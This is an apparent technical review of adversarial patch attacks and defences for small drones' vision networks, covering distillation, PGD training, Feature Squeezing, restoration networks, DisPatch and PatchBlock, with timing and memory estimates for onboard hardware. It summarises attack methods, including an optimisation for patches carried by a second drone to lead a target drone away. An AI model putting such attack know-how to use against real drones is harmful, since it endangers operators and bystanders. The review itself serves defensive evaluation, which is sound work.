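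| Defence | Fits on a microcontroller | Clean accuracy at 8 bits: objects | People | Coffee plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 87.5 | 91.0 | 97.0 |
| Defensive distillation | Yes | 82.6 | 82.9 | 95.0 |
| PGD training | Yes | 81.8 | 78.5 | 96.0 |
| Ensemble training | Yes | 85.6 | 74.8 | 97.4 |
| Sinkhorn training | Yes | 81.3 | 77.9 | 95.1 |
| Feature Squeezing | With suitable hardware | 83.0 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
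| Pixel Defend | No | 84.9 | – | – |

Retraining can reduce accuracy. PGD training raised the person-detection network's error rate on clean images from 9 to 21.5 per cent.

Pixel Defend's extra network has more than two million weights, too many for a chip with a few megabytes of memory. Feature Squeezing needs no second network, but Costa and Pinto recommend a chip with a signal processor or a floating-point unit to do the smoothing. They give no running times but call the overhead "probably insignificant", and a rough estimate supports this. For the images of people, the filter reads a window of 6 by 6 pixels around each of 27,648 colour values, or about a million values in total. At one value per clock cycle, this would take the Crazyflie's main chip 6 milliseconds, and a real filter would perhaps take several times that. The original form of Feature Squeezing also compares the network's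 outputs for the filtered and unfiltered image to detect attacks, so the network has to run twice.

Costa and Pinto counted a defence as successful if accuracy under attack stayed within 20 percentage points of the undefended network's clean accuracy. Feature Squeezing met this standard for objects and people under every attack they tried. For coffee plants at 8 bits, it did so against only one attack in seven, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.4 per cent.

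They blame the larger size of the coffee images, in which attacks alter more pixels and leave the filter few clean neighbours. But the Carlini-Wagner attack also altered practically every pixel in the images of people, and the filtered network still got 93.7 per cent of those right. The filter's window size may be a better explanation, since it was 6 pixels for people and only 2 for coffee, which meant the coffee images were smoothed much less.

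The good results for Feature Squeezing also come from attacks that were not designed to overcome it. Costa and Pinto reused the images they had built against the undefended networks, reasoning that filters hide gradients and would give a false sense of security. That is a good reason to run a defence-aware attack as well, because without one the retrained networks and the filters have not been tested equally. Costa and Pinto suggest combining PGD or Sinkhorn training with Feature Squeezing, which seems sensible, but they did not test the combination.

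### Distillation and real robustness

Defensive distillation seemed to work well against AutoAttack, which left the 8-bit object network with an accuracy of 65.7 per cent instead of 9.8. The Carlini-Wagner attack gives a different picture. Here the number in front is the average size of the change to the image, and the percentage is the accuracy that remained at 8 bits:

| Network | No defence | Defensive distillation | PGD training |
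|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.26 (5.6%) | 0.26 (5.0%) | 0.66 (18.0%) |
| People | 0.81 (3.3%) | 0.82 (4.5%) | 1.76 (42.6%) |
| Coffee plants | 2.42 (3.3%) | 2.57 (5.0%) | 4.61 (29.5%) |

With PGD training, the attack had to change the images about twice as much and still did less damage. It succeeded against distillation with almost the same changes as before, so distillation seems mainly to have kept AutoAttack from finding the weakness.

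The way distillation works makes this plausible. A classifier turns its raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities with

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is called the temperature. Costa and Pinto trained with a temperature of 20, and the usual procedure is to return to 1 afterwards. At 20, scores of 40 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. At 1, the smaller probability is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, so ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the larger one to exactly 1 and the gradient to zero. An attack that follows the probabilities then has no direction to go in, even though the network gives the wrong answer to the same images as before.

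### Compressing a robust network

Canady and colleagues found that adversarial training helped the full YOLOv3 far more than YOLOv3-tiny. Their second method raised the full network's robustness by more than 25 per cent in some cases. One possible response is to train a large network first and compress it afterwards.

Rounding to 8 bits appears to preserve robustness. Under AutoAttack, Costa and Pinto's PGD-trained networks were 69 to 79 per cent accurate at full precision and 73 to 81 per cent accurate at 8 bits. The attack images came from the full-precision networks, so the 8-bit networks faced only a transfer attack, and the small rise is not evidence that rounding helped. The network for detecting people scored higher under the transfer attack (81.4 per cent) than on clean images (78.5), so the test images seem to differ between measurements, and differences of a few points are best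 ignored.

Using fewer than 8 bits may make a network more vulnerable. Costa and Pinto cite a 2020 study by Song and colleagues in which adversarially trained networks with fewer than 5 bits were more vulnerable than the same networks at full precision. Lin and colleagues proposed a training method that limits how much a change to the input can grow as it passes through the network. If each of ten layers can enlarge a change by a factor of 1.2, it can end up more than six times as large, enough to cross several rounding steps. If the factor is 0.95, the change shrinks to about 60 per cent of its original size. The method keeps this factor, the Lipschitz constant, below 1, and they combined it with adversarial training and Feature Squeezing.

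Even with 8-bit weights, YOLOv3 is too big for the Crazyflie's AI deck. The network has more than 60 million weights and the deck has 8 MB of working memory, so a developer would have to prune at least 87 per cent of the weights, even before leaving room for images and intermediate results.

Pruning on this scale changes a network far more than 8-bit rounding does. In the worked example, rounding changed the weight of 0.058 by 0.002, whereas pruning would set it to zero. Developers usually train a pruned network further to recover lost accuracy, and if they use only clean images, this could undo some of the adversarial training. Costa and Pinto did not test pruning, so their reassuring 8-bit results don't cover it. They also did not test whether a small network can inherit robustness by imitating a large, robust one. Defensive distillation has a different purpose, so its results are little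 evidence of whether this works. A developer who uses either method should repeat the attacks on the finished network, including attacks transferred from the full-size version.

### A palm-sized drone led away by another drone

The PULP-Frontnet network lets a Crazyflie follow a person. It takes greyscale images of 160 by 96 pixels and outputs the person's position relative to the drone and the direction they face. The controller uses this output to compute where to fly to keep the person in the middle of the picture.

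In *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues designed a patch for a second drone to carry in front of the target drone's camera. The patch is meant to make the network report the person at a position the attacker chooses, wherever the person really is. Earlier attacks on DroNet only pushed the outputs as far as possible from the correct ones, so the attacker had no control over where the drone went.

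One patch has to produce several false positions $\bar{p}_1, \dots, \bar{p}_K$, depending on where it appears in the picture. The program therefore looks for the patch $P$ and the placements $T_1, \dots, T_K$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{C\in S}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \bar{p}_k - f_\theta\big(\text{place}(C,P,T_k)\big)\big\rVert$$

where $S$ is the set of training images $C$ and each $T_k$ determines the patch's size and position in the image. The patch always stays upright, because an ordinary multirotor cannot choose its tilt freely.

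Hanfeld and colleagues tested this attack on stored images from the network's public dataset, with two false positions, each a metre ahead and a metre to one side. Optimising the patch and its placements together could get stuck in a poor solution. Then refining the placements from many random starting points lowered the average error by 42 per cent but took about 30 times as long. The extra time hardly protects the drone, because the attacker can do this work before the flight.

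In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023), the attacking drone can carry up to four patches on the sides of a box and turns to show a different one. A program calculates where the victim would fly in response to each patch and false position, chooses the option that brings the victim closest to the attacker's goal, and moves the patch into place. Hanfeld and colleagues applied the method to both the ordinary and quantised versions of PULP-Frontnet. They also tested it in real flights with two drones, where the attacker led away a drone that was supposed to follow a person.

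The attacker needs a lot of information. Hanfeld and colleagues had the network's weights, which are public, and their method requires the victim's current position and heading. They also added 2,116 images from flights in their own lab to the 4,028 public ones so that the patches would work in different surroundings. An attacker outdoors would have to track the victim precisely and keep the patch in its view.

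Compression does not add protection here, because any network for this drone already has to be compressed. PULP-Frontnet also outputs a position without a confidence score, so there is no threshold for the defender to adjust. A small smoothing filter would blur the adversarial patch's fine detail but leave its larger shapes.

Retraining looks more promising. A developer could paste random patches into the training images, as ARMOR does for detectors, and keep the person's correct position as the label. Neither paper by Hanfeld and colleagues lists a defence among its contributions. Costa and Pinto tested their six defences on stored images, so their results cannot show how well any of these would work on a flying drone.

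## Restoring the image with a small neural network

An operator who buys a finished detector often can't retrain it, because the supplier has already frozen and quantised the network for a small computer. *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud, 2024) describes a defence for this case that leaves the detector unchanged and puts a much smaller network in front of it. The smaller network redraws every camera image to replace any patch with the part of the vehicle underneath. It treats the patch as an obstruction, so it doesn't have to determine whether a pattern is adversarial. A September 2025 revision of the paper left the main results unchanged.

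### Painting the vehicle back

The small network is an *autoencoder*. Its first half, the encoder, turns the image into a series of increasingly coarse grids of numbers. On the coarsest grids, one number can reflect most of a car, including the parts around the patch. The second half, the decoder, enlarges these grids step by step until it has an image of the original size. Pathak and colleagues chose a variant called Attention U-Net, in which direct connections also carry fine detail from the encoder to the decoder, and the network learns how much weight to give each part of that detail.

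The encoder is EfficientNet-B0, a compact network already trained on ImageNet. Its coarsest grid was dropped and a finer one added, because vehicles are small in drone images. Including a slim decoder, the network has about 1.2 million weights, compared with 7 to 21 million for the detectors it is meant to protect.

In training, the program covers the vehicles in a drone image $x$ with patches, and the network has to return the original. The loss adds up the squared errors over all pixels:

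$$L(x, x^c) \propto \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\,(x_{ij}-x^c_{ij})^2$$

Here $x^c$ is the network's output, and $i$ and $j$ index rows and columns. Squaring the error favours guesses that lie between the plausible values. Suppose a hidden pixel is equally likely to have a brightness of 0.2 or 0.8. A guess of 0.5 is always off by 0.3, so its squared error is 0.09. A guess of 0.2 is right half the time and off by 0.6 otherwise, so its average squared error is 0.18. The network therefore tends to output an average of the plausible vehicles, which may contribute to the translucent look that Pathak and colleagues noticed where a patch had been.

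The training patches are ordinary textures from the Describable Textures Dataset, a public collection of photographs. Adversarial patches look much like these textures, but each one depends on the detector it targets and the method used to make it. A network trained on adversarial patches might therefore need retraining whenever the operator changes the detector or attackers find a new method. Training on textures avoids this problem, and the same restoration network can in principle work in front of any detector.

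### How much a grey square hides

Pathak and colleagues tested seven detectors of cars, vans, buses and trucks on VisDrone, a public collection of drone images taken from many heights and angles. The attacker had a copy of the detector and its training images, and the patch covered 20 per cent of each vehicle's bounding box. The researchers left out vehicles smaller than 0.1 per cent of the image. At the input size of 640 by 640 pixels, a square vehicle just above that limit measures about 20 by 20 pixels and its patch about 9 by 9.

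They repeated the test with plain grey patches and with random patterns of the same size. The attack success ratios, without any defence, were:

| Detector | Weights (millions) | Grey | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-SSD | 13.4 | 63% | 66% | 92% |
| ResNet50-RetinaNet | 17.5 | 54% | 56% | 84% |
| DenseNet121-RetinaNet | 14.4 | 54% | 58% | 90% |
| EfficientDet-D3 | 12.0 | 46% | 52% | 76% |
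| EfficientDet-Lite4 | 15.1 | 48% | 50% | 72% |
| YOLOv5-Small | 7.0 | 51% | 51% | 85% |
| YOLOv5-Medium | 20.9 | 53% | 55% | 88% |
| Average | | 53% | 55% | 84% |

Covering a fifth of the box with plain grey thus achieves nearly two thirds of what the optimised pattern does.

Pathak and colleagues calculated these percentages by averaging the ASR over a range of detection thresholds and then over the four vehicle classes. Buses therefore count as much as cars, although VisDrone contains far more cars. Average recall, another measure of how many vehicles a detector finds, fell less steeply. Its mean across the seven detectors was 0.82 without a patch, 0.65 with a grey patch and 0.40 with an adversarial one. Average recall usually includes boxes with low scores, so the detectors probably still drew boxes around many of the "hidden" vehicles, but with low scores.

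The effect of obstruction also depends on the type of vehicle. *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas, 2023) measured it for YOLOv5-Small. Average precision for cars fell from 0.87 to 0.70 with a random patch and to 0.27 with an adversarial one. For trucks it fell from 0.46 to 0.14 and 0.03. The drop from the random patch was therefore about 28 per cent of the drop from the adversarial patch for cars, and 74 per cent for trucks. For an operator who only watches cars, the adversarial pattern matters more, and obstruction less, than the averages suggest.

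### What restoration recovers

With the restoration network in front of the detectors, the adversarial patch's average ASR fell from 84 to 59 per cent. Of every 100 vehicles that the detector found before the attack, roughly 41 stay visible instead of 16, so most are still hidden.

At first sight the remaining 59 per cent looks like the effect of mere obstruction, since a grey square hides 53 per cent without a defence. But the network helps against ordinary patches too. Pathak and colleagues report relative improvements of about 13 per cent for grey patches and 21 per cent for random ones, which works out as follows:

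| Patch | No defence | With restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 53% | about 46% |
| Random | 55% | about 44% |
| Adversarial | 84% | 59% |

Without the defence, the adversarial pattern hides 31 more vehicles in every hundred than a grey square does. With the defence running, the difference falls to about 13. Restoration removes more than half of the effect specific to the pattern, but only about an eighth of the effect of covering the vehicle.

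Oddly, the network does least against the plainest patch, a grey square, possibly because it learned to remove textures and a grey square has none. Pathak and colleagues concede that patterns unlike the training textures are likely to escape removal. They optimised their own attack patches for smooth transitions and printable colours, so the 59 per cent already applies to patterns of that kind. The result for grey squares suggests that a much plainer decal could be harder to remove.

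A partial recovery can still help a tracker, which doesn't need a detection in every image. If the images were independent, restoration would cut the chance of missing a vehicle five times in a row from 42 to 7 per cent. But successive images show the same car with the same patch, so the real improvement is smaller.

For comparison, Pathak and colleagues also built a masking network with the same architecture and training, which marks the patch and paints it black instead of restoring the vehicle. They concluded that masking alone was not enough, but published the comparison only as a graph, without average figures. Even perfect masking only turns an adversarial patch into a black one, which presumably hides about as many vehicles as a grey one. Black squares can also create new errors. *DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) found that two detectors sometimes reported an object where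 the PAD filter had blacked out a patch.

This doesn't prove that restoration is better. Its 59 per cent is higher than the 53 per cent for a grey square, so a masking network that found every patch might have done just as well. The comparison is also weak evidence about published masking defences, which can use knowledge of the detector that Pathak and colleagues deliberately withheld from theirs.

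### Time, memory and toy vehicles

The restoration network added about 4 per cent to the average processing time per image, without quantisation or other optimisation. Neither version of the paper names the computer used, so the overhead on a drone is hard to estimate. In the Underload tests, YOLOv5s took 30.8 milliseconds per image on a Jetson Xavier NX, 2.5 milliseconds under the limit for processing 30 images per second. An overhead of 4 per cent on that board would add 1.2 milliseconds and stay within the limit, but 10 per cent would add 3.1 milliseconds and exceed it.

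Even with few weights, the network may run slowly, because it applies each weight at many positions in the image. It may also need a lot of memory. The decoder's smallest level has 16 filters, and if it works at the full 640 by 640 pixels, its output contains 6.6 million numbers, which would take up 6.6 MB at 8 bits each. The weights need another 1.2 MB, so the two would almost fill the 8 MB of working memory on the Crazyflie's AI deck and leave no room for a detector. The method is better suited to a VOXL 2 or a Jetson, unless the developer shrinks the images considerably.

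For the physical test, Pathak and colleagues photographed 1:50 scale toy vehicles from 1 to 6 feet above, equivalent to about 15 to 91 metres for real vehicles. They retrained YOLOv5s on roughly a hundred pictures of the toys and optimised patches to hide the toys from it. In the one example they show, a printed patch hides a car and the restoration network makes it detectable again. They reasonably call this a proof of concept, but they give no success rate for the patch or the defence.

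### Attackers who know the defence, and flights without attackers

The attacker in these tests knew the detector but not the restoration network. Pathak and colleagues report no defence-aware attack, whereas Wang and colleagues ran one against ARMOR. Such an attack would be easy to set up, because an attacker with a copy of the autoencoder can compute gradients through it. A restoration network that works with any detector is also a more attractive target, since many operators may use the same one.

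The other missing test is on clean images. The network redraws every image, attacked or not, and any detail it loses may matter for a vehicle only 20 pixels wide. The training procedure also puts a patch on every vehicle in the image, so the network may have learned to treat every vehicle as patched and might paint over a sunroof or a load of timber.

A patch on the smallest vehicles covers about 80 of the image's 409,600 pixels, so the network can achieve a low loss only if it copies the rest of the image accurately. An operator can easily check whether the copy is good enough for the detector by comparing average precision on clean images with and without the network, and should do so before the first flight.

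### Larger restoration networks

DisPatch, the defence that Ma and colleagues developed, limits the damage to clean images by keeping most of the original pixels. It uses a *diffusion model*, a network that produces realistic images by removing noise in several steps. The program divides the image into 32 by 32 squares, like a checkerboard. The diffusion model redraws the "black" squares using the "white" ones as context, then does the reverse, and the two results together form a completely redrawn image $\tilde I$. The program compares this with the original $I$ and sorts the pixels into two groups, those that changed a lot and those that changed little. The final image is

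$$\hat I = A\odot\tilde I + (1-A)\odot I$$

where $A$ equals 1 for the pixels that changed a lot and 0 for the others. There are always two groups, so the program replaces some pixels even when the image contains no patch.

DisPatch did little harm to detection on photographs of people without patches. Averaged over three detectors, mAP rose from 0.939 without a defence to 0.951 with DisPatch, while average recall fell from 0.718 to 0.705. Under three kinds of attack, DisPatch raised mAP from 0.686 to 0.893. Ma and colleagues think mAP rose slightly on clean images because the diffusion model and the detectors were trained on the same photographs. A drone operator would presumably need a diffusion model trained on aerial images to get a similar result.

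DisPatch also worked on printed patches, in a larger test than the one with the toy cars. Ma and colleagues attached a 12-inch patch to a person and selected 600 video frames. Counting only detections with a confidence above 0.9, YOLOv3 missed the person in 80 to 100 per cent of frames without the defence, depending on the light, and in 17 to 26 per cent with it. They also report that DisPatch is strongly robust against attacks designed with knowledge of the defence.

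Speed is the obstacle to using DisPatch on drones. It takes 0.32 seconds per image on an A100 server card, during which a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 3.2 metres. A Jetson would need considerably longer. Ma and colleagues recommend DisPatch for work without a tight deadline, such as reviewing surveillance video after an event. An operator could use it the same way on recorded drone footage.

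Other recent methods first locate the patch and then fill the gap with plausible content (*inpainting*). Pathak and colleagues had suggested this combination for future work. *DiffPAD* (2025) uses a diffusion model to do both. *Diffbias* (2026) also uses a single diffusion model for the two steps and reports no loss of accuracy on clean images, but its test images are ground-level photographs.

APEX, the defence in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), runs the detector with a very low threshold, for example 0.1, and looks for patches only in and around the resulting boxes. It then repairs the image with an existing inpainting network. Searching only these areas helps with tiny patches, which are easy to overlook in a large picture, so APEX should suit aerial images. But it relies on a patch not pushing an object's score below that threshold. In the ARMOR tests,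 a printed patch reduced the undefended detector's average confidence to 0.01 on the side street, so APEX might never have looked for a patch there. It also runs a separate segmentation network to trace the patch's outline, which makes it a heavy load for a small drone.

Some recent research on restoring drone images does not address adversarial attacks. *Compositional-Degradation UAV Image Restoration* (2026) tested a YOLOv8n detector on drone images with one or more kinds of degradation. The detector's mAP was 0.542 on clean images and 0.097 on degraded ones. The best restoration method raised it to 0.252, recovering about a third of the loss. The detector stayed unchanged, as in the tests by Pathak and colleagues, so training it on restored images might recover more.

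## Filtering suspicious image regions on the processor: PatchBlock

A restoration network adds work for the GPU, which already runs the detector. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that runs on the CPU instead. The filter looks for areas whose statistics differ from the rest of the image and simplifies them before the image reaches the detector. It contains no neural network, needs no training and can in principle work with any detector.

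### Comparing each chunk with its neighbours

The filter moves a square window across the image and cuts out overlapping chunks. Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose chunks of 50 by 50 pixels. Smaller chunks locate a patch more precisely, but there are more of them to process.

The filter then calculates the *mutual information* between each chunk and the chunks next to it, which measures how far knowing one pixel helps to predict another:

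$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $X$ is the brightness of a pixel in the chunk, $Y$ is the brightness of a pixel in a neighbouring chunk, and $p(x,y)$ is the share of pixel pairs with values $x$ and $y$. Suppose all pixels are black or white, and both are equally common. If the two pixels always match, the mutual information is 1 bit (with logarithms to base 2). If they match 80 per cent of the time, it drops to 0.28 bits. If they match only half the time, it is zero, because knowing one pixel doesn't help predict the other.

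In one example image, the chunks that overlapped an adversarial patch had unusually high mutual information. The paper also argues that patches disrupt the normal relation between neighbouring areas, which could lower the value. The next step looks for both unusually high and unusually low values, so the filter doesn't depend on whether patches raise or lower mutual information.

An earlier version compared each chunk with the whole image. Comparing it only with its neighbours cut this step from about 250 to 60 milliseconds on a Lambda Tensorbook, a laptop with an eight-core Intel processor. The step still takes around four fifths of the filter's running time for a small image.

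### Isolating the outliers

PatchBlock finds the unusual chunks with an *isolation forest*, a collection of trees that repeatedly split the data until each item is alone. Suppose five chunks have mutual information of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 2.0 bits. An ordinary isolation tree makes its first cut at a random point between 0.2 and 2.0. The gap between 0.5 and 2.0 takes up 83 per cent of that range, so the first cut will probably separate the outlier. Isolating the 0.3 requires cuts on both sides of it, and most first cuts fall in neither gap. On average, it takes 1.2 cuts to isolate the outlier and 3.4 to isolate the 0.3.

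Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues (2023), in *ODDR*, the forerunner of PatchBlock, give the formula that turns the number of cuts into a score:

$$s(x) = 2^{-E(h(x))/c(n)} \qquad c(n) = 2H(n-1) - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

$E(h(x))$ is the average number of cuts over all trees, $n$ is the number of items, and $H(i)$ is the sum $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{i}$. For five items, $c$ is 2.57, so the outlier scores 0.73 and the value 0.3 scores 0.40. Scores near 1 indicate an outlier.

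PatchBlock replaces the random cuts with targeted ones. For each candidate cut, it compares the distance between the averages on the two sides with the spread within each side, then picks the cut that best separates the two sides. In the example, that cut lies between 0.5 and 2.0, so the tree isolates the outlier immediately. To save time, PatchBlock skips candidates that are unlikely to be the best.

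Rebuilding the filter would require some guesswork. The pseudocode does not include mutual information when it passes the chunks to the forest, so it is unclear how the two scores combine. The recommended outlier threshold of 1 per cent presumably means that the filter treats the most unusual 1 per cent of chunks as suspicious, but the pseudocode would select 99 per cent of them at that value. The paper also gives no step size for the window. With steps of 10 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels would yield 324 chunks, of which the filter would select three.

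Because the percentage is fixed, the filter also always selects something, even when there is no patch. ODDR partly avoids this by acting only where at least 20 to 30 suspicious pieces form a cluster.

### Flattening what stands out

PatchBlock doesn't paint the selected chunks black. It simplifies them by *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which writes a grid of pixels $M$ as a sum of simple patterns:

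$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \dots$$

Within each pattern, every row has the same profile of light and dark, but it can be stronger, weaker or inverted from row to row. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ give the patterns' strengths. Starting with the strongest, the filter keeps patterns until their singular values make up 85 to 90 per cent of the total, and drops the rest. If the values are 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1, it keeps the first three patterns, which account for 18 of the total of 20.

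This mild change limits the damage when the filter selects a harmless chunk by mistake. In the ODDR tests, SVD gave results up to 15 per cent better than filling the area with its average, lowest or highest pixel value. However, a patch made of a few broad shapes has most of its strength in the first patterns, so much of it may survive.

### Accuracy recovered on photographs

Chattopadhyay and colleagues first tested PatchBlock on image classifiers, using 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs per run. The attacks were the Google Adversarial Patch of 2017 and a noise patch called LAVAN. These are the percentages of correct answers on a Jetson Orin Nano:

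| Network | Patch | Clean | No filter | PatchBlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Google | 78.2 | 0.7 | 65.5 |
| | LAVAN | 76.0 | 0.0 | 63.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Google | 78.6 | 3.1 | 66.0 |
| | LAVAN | 79.6 | 3.3 | 70.7 |
| ViT-16 | Google | 84.0 | 0.1 | 78.1 |
| | LAVAN | 84.6 | 6.5 | 83.2 |

On the other two computers, ResNet-50 reached 68.0 and 68.7 per cent against the Google patch. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute such differences to the random choice of photographs, which is reasonable for a point or two. But in the last row ViT-16 reached 83.2 per cent against LAVAN, compared with only about 73 per cent on the other computers. With samples of 1,000, random choice can't explain a 10-point difference, so the 83.2 may be an error.

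According to the abstract, PatchBlock causes minimal loss of accuracy on clean images, but the tables include no results for filtered clean images, even though the filter alters part of every image.

The object detection experiments used YOLOv4 and the AdvYOLO patch, which hides people. On the INRIA photographs of pedestrians, the results were 100 per cent on clean images, 14.28 per cent under attack and 92.86 per cent with PatchBlock. However, the table labels the first two figures "accuracy" and the third "average precision". These are different measures, so the 79-point difference between the second and third figures does not properly measure recovery.

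The test was probably also very small. The percentages 14.28 and 92.86 match 4 and 26 out of 28, and several of ODDR's results on the same photographs are also multiples of one twenty-eighth. If there were only 28 cases, the true rate with the filter could plausibly be anywhere from 77 to 98 per cent. On CASIA, the other set of photographs, the figures were 17.07 per cent under attack and 100 per cent with the filter. This is encouraging, but the comparison again mixes the two measures.

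### How fast the filter is

PatchBlock's running times are more informative than those of most defences, because they come from boards that a drone can carry:

| | Tensorbook laptop | Jetson Orin, 12 CPU cores | Jetson Orin Nano, 6 CPU cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 0.018 s | 0.061 s | 0.072 s |
| Filter, 224 × 224 pixels | 0.074 s | 0.204 s | 0.318 s |
| Filter, 416 × 416 pixels (INRIA) | 0.326 s | 0.782 s | 1.384 s |
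| Flight at 10 m/s during the second filter time | 3.3 m | 7.8 m | 13.8 m |

These times are too long for a drone that steers by its detector, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider them feasible for real-time use. On the Orin Nano, a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 3.2 metres while the filter processes a small image and 13.8 metres while it processes a detection image, all before the network starts. The other two classifiers took 0.09 and 0.11 seconds on this board, so the filter took roughly three to four times as long as the network it protected.

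Larger images would take longer still. The detection images have 3.4 times as many pixels as the small ones, and the filter took 4.4 times as long on them. At 640 by 640 pixels, the filter would probably take more than three seconds on the Orin Nano.

Running the filter on the CPU leaves the GPU free for the network, so the two can process different images at the same time. With ResNet-50 on the Orin Nano, this overlap would raise throughput from 2.6 to 3.1 images per second, compared with 14 for the network alone. The abstract's claim that PatchBlock preserves throughput is therefore not true for single images.

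To keep the GPU busy, Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest filtering two to four images at once. If the CPU could filter four small images in the time it needs for one, throughput would rise to nearly 13 images per second. They don't report throughput for batches, however. The filter already calculates the mutual information of many chunks in parallel, so one image may occupy all the cores, in which case such a gain is doubtful.

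Processing images in batches delays results even if a batch of four takes no longer to process than a single image. With a camera that delivers an image every 33 milliseconds, the first of four images waits 100 milliseconds for the last one. Filtering then takes 318 milliseconds and the network 72, so the first result arrives after 0.49 seconds, during which the drone flies 4.9 metres. Without batching, it would arrive after 0.39 seconds. Batching is useful for searching recorded footage, where only the total processing time matters.

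The published times also don't include any competition from the drone's other software for the same CPU cores.

The energy figures are harder to use. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report 15.8 joules per batch for PatchBlock, 20.6 for ODDR and 48.9 for Jedi, another filter, based on the laptop's power sensors. The running times printed beside them (0.317, 0.431 and 1.133 seconds per image) seem to come from the Orin Nano, because the 0.317 seconds for PatchBlock matches its time there and not on the laptop. An upper limit is more helpful for estimating the drain on the drone's battery. If the whole Orin Nano drew its maximum of 25 watts while filtering, it would use about 8 joules on a small image and about 35 on a detection image.

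### Other ways to find and remove a patch

ODDR uses smaller pieces, 20 by 20 pixels, and ordinary random cuts. It appears to be more accurate than PatchBlock, with 75.6 per cent for ResNet-50 against the Google patch, but the attack in its tests was weaker, leaving the undefended network with 38.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 3 per cent in PatchBlock's tests. PatchBlock's comparison table omits ODDR and Jedi. Several scores in the table are identical to those in the ODDR paper, where two of the rival filters were tested on a larger network, ResNet-152, under the weaker attack. PatchBlock's lead of 1.6 points over the next best method is therefore weak evidence that it is more accurate.

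Jedi measures *entropy*, which is high where many different pixel values occur about equally often. According to *SpaNN* (2025), Jedi computes an entropy map, keeps the areas above a threshold derived from clean images, and uses an autoencoder to refine the outline of the patch. It then fills the area by inpainting. In the ODDR tests, Jedi reached 64.4 per cent against the Google patch on ResNet-152, and ODDR reached 79.1 per cent.

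*Segment and Complete* (SAC; Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to mark the pixels of a patch, first on 50,000 attacked images and then on patches designed to evade it. A separate step then completes the outline by assuming that the patch is square and covering every square that roughly fits the marked pixels. Suppose the network marks 7,000 of the 10,000 pixels in a patch and nothing else. The marked area then differs from the true square by 30 per cent of the square's area. The program starts with a tolerance of 10 per cent, finds no match, raises the tolerance to 37 per cent and covers the whole patch.

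SAC paints the patch black. This worked well on xView, a collection of overhead images. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels lowered mAP from 27.2 to 5.3 per cent, and SAC brought it back up to 23.2 per cent. SAC did not reduce accuracy on clean images. But Liu and colleagues placed each patch at a random position in the image. Tests by Pathak and colleagues with grey squares suggest that a black square on a car's roof would hide much of the car.

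*Segment and Recover* (SAR; Gu and Jafarnejadsani, 2025) therefore fills in the removed area instead. It builds on the PAD filter, which recompresses the image as a JPEG, maps how much each pixel changes, and averages this map with a map of local mutual information. A general-purpose segmentation network outlines the patch exactly, and an inpainting network fills the area. On VisDrone's drone images, SAR located 93 per cent of the patches, compared with 11 per cent for PAD.

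SAR's detection results are less clear. With patches covering 20, 30 and 40 per cent of a car's box, it raised the recall of the DETR detector from 0.30 to 0.66, from 0.53 to 0.62 and from 0.36 to 0.75, respectively. Undefended YOLOv11, however, scored 0.57 on clean images and between 0.58 and 0.69 under these attacks, so the patches seem to have done no harm. Gu and Jafarnejadsani call the measure "certified recall", but they do not provide the kind of proof a certified defence needs.

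AntiStyler, which Yankelev, Hofman and colleagues presented in 2026, requires no training. It masks pixels whose style looks random, then cleans up the mask with a series of simple filters. *AntiStyler* reports that in tests that included printed patches, the method raised mAP by 8 to 15 points under attack, with no loss on clean images.

Comparing the speed of these methods is difficult because almost every one ran on different hardware:

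| Defence | What it does to the patch | Hardware | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBlock | Simplifies it | Orin Nano, CPU | 0.32 s (small), 1.38 s (detection) |
| ODDR | Simplifies it | AMD Ryzen 5955, CPU | 0.034 s (small), 0.041 s (detection) |
| ODDR, timed for PatchBlock | Simplifies it | Probably Orin Nano | 0.43 s |
| Jedi, timed for PatchBlock | Fills it in | Probably Orin Nano | 1.13 s |
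| SAC | Blackens it | Server with RTX 2080 Ti cards | – |
| SAR | Fills it in | One GPU, model not named | 0.055 to 0.057 s |
| AntiStyler | Masks it | Not named in the abstract | 0.08 to 0.10 s (10 to 12 FPS) |

The two ODDR rows differ by a factor of almost 13, apparently only because they were measured on different computers. SAR and AntiStyler could therefore be much slower on a Jetson than in the table. SAR roughly doubles the time per image even on the GPU used to test it. Inpainting accounts for nearly all of the added time. Finding the patch supposedly takes less than a millisecond, which is surprisingly fast for a step that involves a segmentation network.

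### Smooth patches and small cars

Most of these filters rely on a patch being busier or more random than its surroundings. A smooth patch, like those that SHIELD and PAD performed poorly on in the ARMOR tests, may have no more entropy than a painted roof. A patch that imitates a real object, such as an animal, contains the textures and edges found in ordinary photographs. Gu and Jafarnejadsani report that SAC performs poorly on natural-looking patches, and that a translucent patch can bypass their own method.

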